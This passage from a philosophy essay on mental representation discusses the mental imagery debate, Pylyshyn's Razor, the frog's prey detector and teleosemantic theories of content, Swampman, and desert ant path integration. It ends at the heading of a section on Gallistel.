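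Experimenters needed a task in which people would have no reason to simulate anything. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker devised one in *Spontaneous imagery scanning in mental extrapolation* (1982). They showed people a few dots, removed them, then showed an arrow and asked whether it pointed to a place where one of the dots had been. The instructions didn't mention images or scanning, but people still took longer to answer when the dot had been further from the arrow. It is hard to believe that they were all simulating a scan that nobody had asked them to imagine.

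Pylyshyn has a different explanation for experiments in which people project an image onto something they can see. He thinks that visual attention can keep track of several places in a visible scene at once. If a person remembers that a dot was *there*, on a screen in front of her, the distance from there to the arrow is a real distance on the screen, so she doesn't need a second space in her head. This seems a reasonable account of the arrow experiment, but it doesn't cover someone who scans the island map with her eyes shut. For that case, Pylyshyn has to go back to tacit knowledge.

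### Images in the visual cortex

If a literal inner picture exists, the obvious place to look for it is the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. Neighbouring patches of cortex there respond to neighbouring parts of what a person sees, so the area contains a real, though distorted, spatial map of the visual field.

For *Topographical representations of mental images in primary visual cortex* (1995), Kosslyn and three colleagues recorded brain activity while people with closed eyes imagined objects at different sizes. When the imagined object was larger, the activity was further forward in the visual cortex, as it is when people see larger objects. Twenty years later, Thomas Naselaris and colleagues used activity in early visual areas to identify which of several remembered works of art a person was picturing.

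Some of Kosslyn's readers thought that this kind of evidence had ended the debate. Pylyshyn argued that even if all the findings were correct, they wouldn't show that images are pictures. By the standards of Baker and colleagues, successful decoding doesn't show that the brain uses the information, let alone that it uses the spatial layout. To explain the results with the island map, a picture theorist would have to show that imagining the speck's journey takes time *because* something has to travel across the cortex, and finding activity in the right places doesn't show this.

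Later studies also made it doubtful that imagery needs the primary visual cortex. Holly Bridge and colleagues (2012) described a man who was almost completely blind because of damage to this area on both sides of the brain. He still had vivid mental images, and when he formed them, the activity in the rest of his brain looked like that of sighted people. Alfredo Spagna and colleagues (2021) pooled many brain-imaging studies. They found reliable activity during visual imagery in a region of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, but not in the early visual cortex.

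Joel Pearson and Kosslyn nevertheless announced the end of the imagery debate in the title of a 2015 article. They argued that the brain uses several formats, including a picture-like one. This claim is more modest than the claim that all mental images are pictures in the primary visual cortex, and it is compatible with the case of the blind man. But it doesn't answer Pylyshyn's question about how a spatial layout would explain the way people use images in thinking.

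Pylyshyn's alternative, which he called the "null hypothesis", is that thinking in images uses the same mechanisms and the same format as other thinking, and differs only in being about how things look. He admitted that he didn't really believe it, but he defended it because he thought nobody had yet said what other difference there was. Imagery clearly shares some mechanisms with vision, as Pylyshyn accepted. This gives us some reason to doubt that all thinking uses the same mechanisms, but it is much weaker evidence about format. The literal version of the picture theory now looks weaker than it did in 1995, but whether images have a special format is still disputed.

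### When beliefs make no difference

Pylyshyn's test can give strong evidence for representations, but only weak evidence against them. If a process responds rationally to a new belief, it must have some way of taking account of what the belief is about. Pylyshyn thinks this requires representations that can combine with one another in reasoning. But a process that doesn't respond to beliefs may still use more limited representations.

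A pocket calculator, for example, has no beliefs or desires for us to change, but it has internal states that stand for numbers. The parser may be similar. A listener's general beliefs don't affect how the parser analyses a sentence, yet Pylyshyn thinks there is good evidence that it stores parts of the analysis as symbols. A patient's beliefs don't affect the knee-jerk reflex either, but we have no reason to mention representations when explaining it.

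Penetrability is therefore sufficient evidence for representation but not necessary. Pylyshyn reversed this in the 1988 talk, calling penetrability "a necessary but not a sufficient reason" for inferring that a process uses explicit representations. This looks like a slip, because in the next sentence he says that processes other than reasoning are also governed by representations, and that other evidence is needed to detect them. If penetrability were necessary, no impenetrable process could be governed by representations.

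### The argument behind the Razor

Pylyshyn uses a comparison with free parameters to decide what we should assume when a process is impenetrable and we have no other evidence about whether it uses representations. Free parameters are the numbers in a theory that a scientist can adjust to fit the data. A straight line has two, its slope and its starting height. If five points lie close to a straight line, the fit is informative because they could easily have lain elsewhere. But a curve with five free parameters can be made to pass through any five points (as long as no two are directly above one another), so its fit is uninformative.

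Pylyshyn thinks that rules and representations are rather like free parameters in theories of reasoning. People can believe all sorts of things, and their beliefs change from one situation to the next. If we can credit them with any beliefs we like, we can explain almost anything they do. But the architecture stays more or less the same, except for changes with biological causes such as growth and hormones, so we can't adjust it to fit each new experiment. Pylyshyn concludes that we should attribute as much as possible to the architecture.

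He also says that we should look for the *least powerful* architecture that could produce the whole range of observed behaviour. This is consistent with his previous advice, because the less a machine can do, the less we need stored instructions to explain what it does. If a machine can only add, we can explain why it adds by describing how it is built. A general-purpose computer can do many other things, so to explain why it is adding, we have to mention the program stored in it. Pylyshyn notes that Chomsky had set linguists the similar goal of finding the least powerful formal system that could describe the range of human languages.

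The talk was published in 1991 and doesn't contain the name "Pylyshyn's Razor", which Devitt introduced in his book *Ignorance of Language* (2006). The name alludes to Ockham's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Devitt's version is that representations are not to be multiplied beyond necessity. He used it mainly against the idea that speakers have representations of the rules of grammar. According to Slezak (2007), who quotes him, Devitt considers this idea implausible and unsupported.

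Devitt thinks that a rule can be embodied in a system, or built into the way it works, without being represented in it. His favourite example, which he uses in *The "Linguistic Conception" of Grammars* (2013), is the honey bee. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and performs a dance that includes a straight run. The angle between this run and the vertical is the same as the angle between the directions of the food and the sun. The zoologist Karl von Frisch discovered this rule. Something in the bee must make its dances conform to the rule, but we can't learn what from his discovery, and the bee may contain nothing that states the rule. Devitt agrees, however, that the dance itself represents the direction of the food.

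In *Nativism*, Hoffmann is willing to grant that bees embody rules they don't represent, but argues that innate knowledge of language can't work the same way.

Pylyshyn's argument gives Devitt less support than the name "Pylyshyn's Razor" suggests. Pylyshyn was talking about higher thought, where beliefs can vary almost without limit. A parser's states are more constrained because they don't depend on the listener's beliefs. Positing representations in a parser adds something to our theory, but it doesn't give us the same freedom to explain any result. The worry about free parameters is therefore weaker for the kind of mechanism Devitt had in mind, and the case for applying the Razor there rests more on the general appeal of simplicity.

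### Pylyshyn's Razor and the island map

The Razor seems at first to favour Pylyshyn's opponents about mental images, because they explain the distance effect by the architecture, while he explains it by what people know.

Pylyshyn can give two replies. First, we should attribute to the architecture only what it could explain. If the distance effect comes and goes with what people take the task to be, a fixed architecture can't explain it by itself. Second, his explanation doesn't need any new representations. Everybody already knows that travelling further takes longer. Picture theorists have to accept that people know this too, and they add a special medium for images.

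The problem of free parameters remains, though. Pylyshyn can say that a subject who takes longer over longer distances was simulating a journey, and that one who doesn't was simulating something else. His explanation therefore needs independent evidence of what the subject believed and how she understood the task. Pylyshyn's own experiments provide some, because he decided in advance what the subjects would imagine. Such evidence is harder to find for tasks like Finke and Pinker's, in which nobody told the subjects to imagine anything.

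### How much weight should the Razor carry?

Appeals to simplicity often fail to settle anything. Psychologists have used Ockham's razor to argue both that chimpanzees understand what others are thinking and that they don't. We can make one part of a theory simpler by making another part more complicated, and we count only representations when we apply Pylyshyn's Razor.

Consider two vending machines that each sell forty drinks. The first has a separate circuit for each drink, built to release it when the right amount of money goes in, so it needs forty circuits but doesn't represent any prices. The second represents forty prices in a list in its memory, and needs only one circuit to compare the money with the listed price. It isn't obvious which design is simpler, and knowing that wouldn't tell us which one a particular machine uses. It would be better to see how the prices are changed.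 If someone can change them all from an office across town, the machine almost certainly has a list.

In other cases Pylyshyn prefers the theory with more representations. We don't find people who can infer that John went to the store from knowing that John, Mary and Fred went, but can't infer it from knowing that John and Mary went. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that people apply one general rule to both beliefs. The rule can only apply if each belief has parts corresponding to "John went" and the rest. A theory that gave people a separate built-in disposition for every inference might not need these structured representations, but then it would be a coincidence that the dispositions always came together.

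What counts as "necessity" therefore depends on which explanation is best overall. Devitt seems to agree, since he writes that nobody thinks all of an organism's behaviour involves representations, but that the best explanation of some behaviour does. If that is what he means by necessity, the Razor only rules out representations that explain nothing and provides a default when the evidence doesn't settle the question. It isn't a reason to think that a theory with fewer representations is more likely to be true when the other theory explains more.

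*Ignorance of Language* started many arguments, which Devitt's website lists on a page called *Spirited Exchanges*. One was with the philosopher Louise Antony, who criticised the book in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 2008. Among other things, she objected to Devitt's claims that various rules and facts were implausible candidates for being represented. Devitt replied that he had supported his claims about rules, either where he made them or later in the book. He also complained that Antony had discussed a corollary of the Razor instead of the Razor itself, and that doing so didn't help her case.

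But Devitt conceded one point, about the kingfisher. This bird dives for fish it has seen from above the water. Light bends at the surface, so a fish isn't quite where it appears to be, and the kingfisher has to correct for this. Devitt had written that the bird doesn't plausibly represent any facts about refraction and angles. After Antony quoted the sentence, Devitt said he should never have made the claim about angles, which was inconsistent with other things in the book.

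He was right to withdraw it, because a kingfisher could be built to make the correction without representing the law of refraction. But the size of the correction depends on the angle at which the bird sees the fish, so something inside the bird has to vary with that angle and affect the dive. That isn't enough to make it a representation, as the firing pin showed, but it means the angle may help explain where the bird aims. The Razor gives us a reason not to say that the bird represents the law. To decide whether it represents the angle, we would have to find out how the internal state works and whether it can be wrong.

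## The frog's prey detector and the possibility of error

To find out whether the kingfisher represents an angle, we need to know whether one of its internal states can be wrong. Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of question using the frog. A frog flicks out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. It usually catches an insect, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. Has the frog made a mistake about the pellet, and if so, what did it take the pellet to be?

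### What the frog's eye responds to

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerve. They placed each frog in front of the hollow side of an aluminium hemisphere and moved small objects across it with a magnet held behind the metal. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin and his colleagues also wanted to try things that a frog might eat or flee.

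They found four main kinds of fibre. Three responded to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming light, respectively. The fourth kind, which they called convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects that moved into view, and kept responding if the object stopped. These fibres did not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark shape, but they did respond to its corner. They responded more strongly to jerky movements than to smooth ones.

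In one demonstration, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and a convexity detector didn't respond. When they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, the detector responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the response disappeared. The experimenters were tempted to call convexity detectors "bug perceivers".

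The frog's behaviour fits this description. It will starve among dead insects because they don't move, but it will leap at anything the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one. Philosophers later added the example of pellets, which isn't in the 1959 paper. A frog will snap at a pellet swinging past because the pellet is small, dark and moving, and these fibres don't respond to what it is made of.

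Philosophers usually simplify the case by imagining a single inner state, R. Small dark moving things switch R on, and R triggers the snap. A real frog has many fibres that respond to such things, and its brain processes their signals further before the frog snaps.

### Is snapping at a pellet a mistake?

The frog gets no meal from the pellet, but an action can fail even if no representation was false. Suppose burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm and people leave the house. They did not need to leave, whether the alarm means "fire" and was wrong or means "smoke" and was correct. Likewise, R might be a false signal of a fly, or a true signal of a small dark moving thing that turned out to be inedible.

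Whether R is correct on a given occasion depends on what it means:

| If R means | Moving pellet | Edible beetle | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| fly | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| frog food | wrong | correct | wrong |
| small dark moving thing | correct | correct | wrong |
| fly or pellet | correct | wrong | wrong |

We could ask the manufacturer what the smoke alarm is meant to detect. Nobody designed the frog, so a theory of content needs another basis for choosing one row of the table.

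### The disjunction problem

Suppose R fires 100 times, and that flies cause 90 of the firings and pellets cause 10. Then:

P(fly | R) = 90/100 = 0.9

P(fly or pellet | R) = 100/100 = 1

Dretske's definition of information requires a probability of 1, so R carries the information "fly or pellet", just as the cow detector carried "cow or horse". If that is also what R means, all 100 firings are correct. On this theory, the cause of any apparent error becomes part of the content. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B".

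Accepting a lower probability, such as 0.9, would not solve the problem. "Fly" would then qualify, but so would "fly or pellet", because adding an alternative can never make a statement less probable. The same is true of any other threshold. A threshold would also make R's meaning depend on how common pellets are. If an experimenter used so many pellets that they caused 60 of every 100 firings, R would stop meaning "fly" when the frog was being fooled most often.

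Talking about causes instead of probabilities doesn't help. On what Fodor called the crude causal theory, a state means whatever causes it, and pellets cause R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds that the problem isn't limited to errors. If Mick talks about his childhood dog and this reminds Scott of his childhood cat, Scott hasn't mistaken anything for a cat, but the crude theory still implies that his cat thoughts are about either cats or talk of dogs.

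The same problem arises in machine learning. Some researchers have found that large AI models trained on different data come to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and have concluded that the models are converging on a representation of reality. Landau and Keren (2026) reply in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that such comparisons can't show what a model's internal state represents, or distinguish a correct representation from an error.

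### Why not accept the disjunction?

If R means "fly or pellet", the frog is never wrong. Most philosophers reject this reading because they think anything that represents must be able to misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this requirement with Paul Grice and explains it using the example of an inner symbol for cats. If the symbol stands for all cats and nothing else, applying it to a dog has to count as a mistake. Otherwise, nothing separates the things it stands for from the other things that happen to set it off.

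Another reason is that content should help to explain success and failure, as it did with the two callers outside the library. The frog snapped 100 times and got 90 meals. The content "fly" was true those 90 times and false the other 10, so its truth could help explain why some snaps got the frog a meal and others didn't. The truth of "fly or pellet" can't help explain that difference, because it was true all 100 times.

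The test requires only that R *could* be wrong. In a pond without pellets, R might be right for the frog's whole life, but it would still pass if a pellet would have made it wrong.

We also have to word the demand to cover instructions. R may be partly an instruction to snap at a certain place, and an instruction can't be false. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore says that theories should allow for "inapt" contents, which include false reports and commands that one shouldn't obey. An instruction to snap at a pellet would be inapt.

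On a minority view, the possibility of error is a mark of good representations, not a requirement for all of them. Some thoughts seem to support this. Nobody can think "I exist" falsely, and "two plus two is four" couldn't have been false, yet both clearly have content. But their parts also occur in thoughts that can be false, such as "two plus two is five". We can still require that error be possible, as long as we apply the requirement to a whole system of representations instead of to each one.

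R has no parts that could combine in other ways, so this reply can't defend its status as a representation if R always means whatever triggered it. A defender of the minority view could call R a poor representation. But then the firing pin of a gun would also be a poor representation of whatever moves it, and Ramsey's complaint that representations turn up everywhere would apply again.

### Giving the detector a function

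A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. On the most common account, this is because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. A damaged heart that can't pump still has that function. Teleological theories of content, also known as teleosemantics, use this difference between what something does and what it is supposed to do to explain how a representation can be wrong.

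Dretske's cow detector acquired the function of indicating cows through learning. In the frog, R could acquire its function through natural selection. If R indicated flies in the frog's ancestors, and those that snapped in response to it left more offspring, then R would have the function of indicating flies. If a pellet set R off today, R would misrepresent the pellet as a fly.

Dretske's strict notion of indicating creates a difficulty. Selection can favour R for indicating flies only if R did indicate them, which requires that a fly was there every time R fired. If even one firing in a hundred came from a drifting seed, R indicated only "fly or seed". Fodor doubted that such perfect reliability would occur often enough while a function was forming. Dretske assumed suitable background conditions, but it is hard to say which conditions are suitable without already relying on the idea of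 correct perception.

Dretske noticed another difficulty. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, which guide them down towards mud with little oxygen in it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up to water that kills them. This is a natural case of misrepresentation if the function of the magnets is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but if their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly. The bacteria's ancestors survived because the magnets indicated the field and, by doing so, the low oxygen.

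We can say the same of R, which indicated flies by indicating small dark moving things, and indicated those by indicating patterns of light on the retina. To solve this problem, Dretske required in 1986 that the animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If a frog also learned to snap at a buzzing sound, its inner state would no longer correspond to a particular look. If the frog could keep learning, there would be no fixed list of looks and sounds for the state to represent instead of flies.

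Barry Loewer objected that an animal keeps learning until it dies, so the list is fixed only then. Requiring learning also seems to rule out errors by innate senses. Dretske later stopped requiring it for content in general, but still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. His theory therefore doesn't settle how to treat an innate prey detector like the frog's.

### What the frog needs and what it can see

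Ruth Millikan drops the requirement of reliability and looks at the mechanism that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. R's consumer could be the system that catches prey, whose function is to feed the frog. In the past, snapping in response to R fed the frog only when there was food where the tongue went. Millikan concludes that R means "there's frog food", so R is in error when a pellet triggers it.

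On this theory, a signal can mean danger even if most alarms are false. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. The splash can mean danger as long as diving saved enough beavers when the danger was real. In the same way, R could mean food even if only 10 of its 100 firings had led to a meal.

A frog also needs oxygen and gravity to feed, but we don't want R to mean "food in the presence of oxygen and gravity". Millikan can exclude these because they are there whether R fires or not, and she counts only conditions that vary with the representation. It is harder to exclude the conditions that the fly is uninfected and that no crow is nearby, because an infected fly or a crow might kill the frog. Her critics say her theory therefore gives R an absurdly detailed content, something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

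Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary animals called kimus. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an inner state that responds to red. These kimus enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorfs in that direction, because avoiding snorfs is how the climb helped the kimus survive. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly walk up to a red flag planted in a crowd of snorfs. Pietroski thinks it is more natural to say that the state represents red.

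Millikan accepts the consequence. She distinguishes the properties that cause a representation from those it represents, and asks how a tortoise could otherwise think there is food ahead, given that nobody can see whether something is nutritious.

Karen Neander disagrees. She says that a sensory system can have the function of *responding* to something, meaning that selection favoured the system because that thing caused it to go into a certain state. The frog's eyes have never been sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. They responded to a particular look. For Neander, R therefore means roughly "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog makes no error when it responds to a pellet.

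Light from the pellet also causes R, but on Neander's theory R does not mean "pattern of light", because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Her theory also allows for errors, such as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs, which are not small dark moving things.

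Neander thinks her answer fits the science of vision better. According to most theories of vision, we represent the visible surface of an object first and its hidden properties only afterwards. She identifies the relevant cells in the toad as a type called T5-2, and describes their content as a moving wormlike stimulus at a particular place. Toad food that doesn't look like this won't set off the prey-catching response, but a wormlike piece of cardboard could.

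A critic can say that on Neander's theory all 100 of the frog's snaps involved a correct R, so its content doesn't explain why only 90 of them brought a meal. Neander could answer that a theory of vision should explain how the frog picks out an object and locates it. Why this got frogs fed is a further question, and the answer is that most small dark moving things around them were edible. Both are worth explaining, and Millikan's content is suited to explaining how snapping feeds the frog, while Neander's is suited to explaining how the frog finds its target.

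### Which causes depend on which?

Fodor's own solution relies on how a thought's causes depend on one another, not on history. Suppose a person sometimes mistakes shrews for mice. Shrews cause "mouse" thoughts in this person only because mice cause them and shrews look like mice. But mice would still cause these thoughts if the person learned to tell shrews from mice. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and he takes the content to be the cause that the others depend on.

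The theory relies on two claims about what would happen if things were different:

1. If mice didn't cause "mouse" thoughts, shrews wouldn't either.
2. If shrews didn't cause "mouse" thoughts, mice still would.

In *Covariance II*, a chapter of his book on mental representation, Robert Cummins argues that no single way of imagining the changes makes both claims true. Mice and shrews both cause "mouse" thoughts by looking mousey. If this look stopped causing the thoughts, the first claim would be true, but the second would be false, because mice would stop causing them too. Suppose instead that the animals' looks changed. If shrews stopped looking mousey, mice would still cause the thoughts, so the second claim would be true. But if a disease disfigured all the mice, shrews would still look mousey and cause the thoughts, so the first claim would be false.

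Cummins admits that Fodor could specify a different kind of change for each claim. He has no decisive argument against this, but he finds it hard to believe that such an odd pair of conditions is what makes a thought be about mice.

He also imagines a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise by catching shrews instead. A girl called Broomhilda has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one, but she knows that only mice will work. Nobody would have taught her to catch shrews if the tribe hadn't wanted mice, and she wouldn't respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. The dependence goes both ways, yet her thought is about mice. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, not how she acquired them.

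Applied to the frog, Fodor's test favours "small dark moving thing" as the content of R, as Neander's theory does. If all flies turned white, dark pellets would still set off R, and if all pellets turned white, dark flies would still do so, so neither connection depends on the other. But both depend on the fact that small dark moving things set off R, and this would remain true if flies turned white. So again, it isn't an error when a pellet sets off R.

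### Explaining how the frog gets fed

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains representation by combining a correlation with a function. For the correlation, something only has to be more likely when R fires than it would otherwise be. If a fly is in a certain place 1% of the time, but 90% of the time when R fires, then R carries information about flies. It also carries information about pellets and small dark things, so we need to use R's function to determine which of these it represents.

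The functions that matter for Shea are task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Some process has stabilised the production of the outcome. It may have helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce, the animal may have learned to produce it from feedback, or it may have helped to keep the animal alive. For an artefact, deliberate design will do instead.

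Catching food is a task function of the frog. On Shea's account, R represents the condition whose correlation with R most directly explains how the frog performs this task. R's correlation with little black things explains the frog's success only if we add that such things are usually nutritious. Its correlation with nutritious flying objects explains that success without the addition, so Shea takes R to represent nutritious flying objects. He would also include their location, since different cells in the retina lead the frog to strike in different places. R therefore misrepresents when a pellet triggers it, as it does on Millikan's account.

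Shea also agrees with Millikan about simple versions of the kimus. He thinks our intuitions about them come from imagining that they consciously see red, and that we should give these intuitions little weight.

In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) argues that the last step of Shea's theory depends on our preferences. R correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things, and the frog exploits all three correlations equally. If an explanation that mentions nutrition seems simpler and clearer to us, that is because we began by describing the task as getting nutrients. For Egan, content is a convenient way of drawing attention to one correlation, but the explanation doesn't strictly need it. Shea holds instead that the explanatory relations he uses are objective.

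I think there is an objective difference between R's correlation with food and its correlation with small dark moving things. If R still correlated with small dark moving things but none of them were edible, the frogs would starve. If R still correlated with food but the food were pale, they would eat well. So feeding depends on the correlation with darkness only through the correlation with food. But this comparison assumes we are asking why frogs get fed. If we ask how a frog aims its tongue, the thing's location and appearance matter and its edibility doesn't. Egan is right that the theory doesn't determine which of these questions to ask.

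### Does the content have to be precise?

Fodor thought that functions could never settle what R means. If all the small dark moving things in a pond are flies, then a frog that snaps at small dark moving things is also snapping at flies, and both descriptions fit the behaviour that selection favoured. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait *for* the effects that helped. Hearts have always made a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but they were selected for pumping because only that kept animals alive.

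This reply works for hearts, but R's case is harder because both properties helped. The fly's appearance triggered the snap, and its nutrients kept the frog alive. Biological traits often work through a chain of effects like this. In Neander's example, a gene changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope live on higher ground and reach better pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and no single one of them has to be its function.

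Some philosophers would combine the candidate contents. Nicholas Agar suggests that the frog represents small, dark, moving *food*. David Papineau accepts that content is indeterminate in animals that don't have separate beliefs and desires, and sees no problem in this. Shea expects some indeterminacy in any system with so few parts. His theory favours contents about nutrition over contents about appearance, but he doesn't think that a frog could represent a flying insect rather than a flying nutritious object.

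Egan says that if R is a representation at all, there must be a definite answer to whether it means "fly", "frog food" or "small dark moving thing". That seems too strict. A small child who has just learned the word "doggy" may use it in a way that doesn't settle whether it covers wolves. We can still say she is right to call a poodle "doggy" and wrong to call a teapot that.

R is similar. It is correct on all three readings when it fires at a passing fly, and wrong on all three when it fires at an experimenter's hand or at nothing. So R has correctness conditions and can be in error, even if nothing settles whether firing at a pellet is an error. Its content is coarse, but it is not "whatever set R off", which could never be false. Philosophers use the pellet example most, but it is a poor example of a clear mistake. None of this answers Tyler Burge's objection to attributing representations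 to simple detectors at all.

### Swampman

Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Shea all rely on the past to determine what a state is supposed to do. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" walks and talks as Davidson would. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the standard teleological theories his inner states have no functions and he has no beliefs or perceptions.

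Many philosophers can't accept this. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* found in an informal survey that the Swampman case was the main thing keeping its author's colleagues from adopting teleosemantics, even though they also wanted to explain the mind in natural terms.

Millikan and Neander reply that a scientific category groups things that are alike for a reason. Human beings resemble one another because they have a common history, which is why we can learn about some by studying others. Swampman resembles us by coincidence, so he isn't a human being, and we shouldn't assume that his states are representations either. Similarly, the XYZ on Twin Earth looks like water but isn't water.

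Dretske tried to weaken the intuition. He imagined that a storm in a junkyard produced, by chance, a copy of his old car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge didn't move with the amount of petrol. Dretske thought that the gauge wasn't failing to do anything, though we might want to call it broken, because nobody had designed it to measure anything.

This is harder to say about a mind. Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious depends only on the present state of their body. If so, Swampman could have the same sensation of red as Davidson, and it would presumably seem to him that he was seeing something red. It is hard to see how things could seem a certain way to someone who represented nothing. Dretske avoided the problem by denying that Swampman would be conscious, but this makes his view even harder to accept.

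Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, agrees with Millikan that we can't use Swampman as an example of something that represents. But he thinks we can use Swampman the way neuroscientists use brain damage. If an animal can still do a task without a certain brain area, the task probably doesn't depend on that area. Likewise, we can imagine taking away Swampman's history and ask whether the explanations in cognitive science would still work. If they work just as well, they didn't depend on the history.

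The answer may vary from one explanation to another. Suppose the lightning produces a frog. We could explain how it aims its tongue at a fly just as we would for any other frog. It is less clear that we could explain why snapping at a pellet is a mistake, since neither this frog nor any ancestor of it has ever eaten flies. Fodor's theory uses only present dispositions, so it can assign content to the frog's states immediately. But the content it assigns is "small dark moving thing", so snapping at a pellet isn't a mistake on his theory either.

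According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he could gain it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. They point out that this also leaves room for representation, and so for error, in AI systems that have been trained but did not evolve. A swamp frog might not even need to learn. Shea thinks an outcome can become a task function by helping to keep a creature alive, among other ways. Catching food would have done this once the frog had lived on flies for a few weeks, and from then on R could misrepresent a pellet.

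## How a desert ant finds its nest

The frog's detector responds to things in front of the frog, but a desert ant on its way home has to head for a nest it can't see. Ants of the species *Cataglyphis fortis* look for food on flat ground in the Sahara, often with no landmarks in sight. An ant may wander a long way before it finds any. It then walks back in a nearly straight line, without retracing its path, to the tiny hole that is the nest's entrance.

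A desert ant finds its nest by path integration, which sailors call dead reckoning. As the ant walks, it tracks how far it has gone and in what direction, using the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky as a compass. Its nervous system combines these measurements into a running estimate of the direction and distance to the nest, which biologists call the home vector. The word "estimate" already suggests a representation, so we need to look at what the ants do.

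### Adding up a journey

Suppose an ant walks 30 m east and then 40 m north. We can write each stretch as a pair of numbers, metres east and metres north:

outward journey = (30, 0) + (0, 40) = (30, 40)

home vector = (−30, −40)

distance home = √(30² + 40²) = 50 m

The ant should walk 50 m in a direction between south and southwest. A real journey has many more bends, but the sum works the same way, with a new pair of numbers for each short stretch. The ant keeps adding on the way back, so the home vector shrinks. When the vector reaches zero, the ant should be at the nest.

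Suppose an experimenter picks the ant up at the end of its outward journey and puts it down 20 m due east. If the ant relies on its home vector, it will walk the same 50 m in the same direction and start searching 20 m east of the nest.

Real ants behave much like this. When experimenters carry ants to a distant patch of desert, the ants set off in the direction that would have taken them home from the place of capture. They run about the right distance and then search in widening loops around the spot where the nest would have been. They can't be following a scent trail or heading for a familiar view, because the new place has neither. Sommer and Wehner (2004), in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, trained ants in straight channels of different lengths, caught them at the feeder and released them in a parallel channel. The ants tended to stop short, and the shortfall grew with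 the length of the journey.

### Stilts and stumps

The idea that ants measure distance by registering their own steps dates back to at least 1904, but nobody tested it until 2006, when Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf changed the length of ants' legs.

The experimenters trained ants to walk along a 10 m channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they caught the ants and glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, cut the legs of others short, and left the rest unaltered, with 25 ants in each group. They gave each ant some food to carry, put it in a parallel channel, and noted where it stopped running straight and began to pace back and forth. They tested the altered ants again after the ants had been back in the nest and had walked out to the feeder on their new legs.

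| Legs | Median run home, legs changed at the feeder | Median run home, same altered legs both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants with normal legs ran 10.20 m. Ants ran the wrong distance only when their legs had changed between the journey out and the journey home. Stilts alone didn't make them run too far, as the right-hand column shows.

A count of strides would explain this. The experimenters filmed other ants and found that a normal stride was 13.0 mm long, so a run of 10.2 m takes about 785 strides. The same number of 8.6 mm strides would take an ant on stumps about 6.8 m, which is fairly close to the distance those ants ran. An ant on stilts, with 14.8 mm strides, would go only 11.6 m, but those ants ran much further.

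The experimenters pointed out that ants take longer strides when they walk faster. They recalculated the prediction for ants on stilts walking at 0.48 m per second and got 14.25 m, which was close to the result. But the ants on stilts had averaged 0.29 m per second. The experiment therefore gives better support to the claim that ants use their strides than to any exact formula for how they do it. A follow-up, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), describes a mechanism that takes account of stride length and walking speed as well as the number of strides.

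The other explanations fit the evidence less well. If ants timed their journeys, the ants on stilts would have stopped a little early, since they walked slightly more slowly than normal ants. Ants also use the way the ground seems to move beneath them, but only a little. In an earlier experiment, ants would have run 26 m if they had relied only on this cue, but they ran 11.24 m.

### Metres or strides?

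The nest was 10 m from the feeder, but the ants on stilts ran 15 m before they searched for it, so we naturally say they got the distance wrong. Whatever they had stored on the way out was still guiding them, although it no longer fitted the walk home.

But perhaps the ants had stored a number of strides. If an ant took 785 strides out and 785 strides back, the number was correct, and the ant's mistake was to rely on it. The frog raises the same problem, since we could say that its detector correctly registered a small dark thing and that the frog's mistake was to eat it.

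The stored number is useful to an ant only because the number of strides normally goes with distance. If an ant's strides kept changing length at random, an accurate count wouldn't get it home. This is a reason to say that the home vector is about distance, at least if we are explaining how ants get home. The distance needn't be in metres, though. An ant that walks both ways on stilts takes fewer strides than usual and still finds its nest. The method works as long as the ant's stride length is the same on both legs of the trip, so it fails if the ant is put on stilts at the feeder.

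### Gallistel's case for representation

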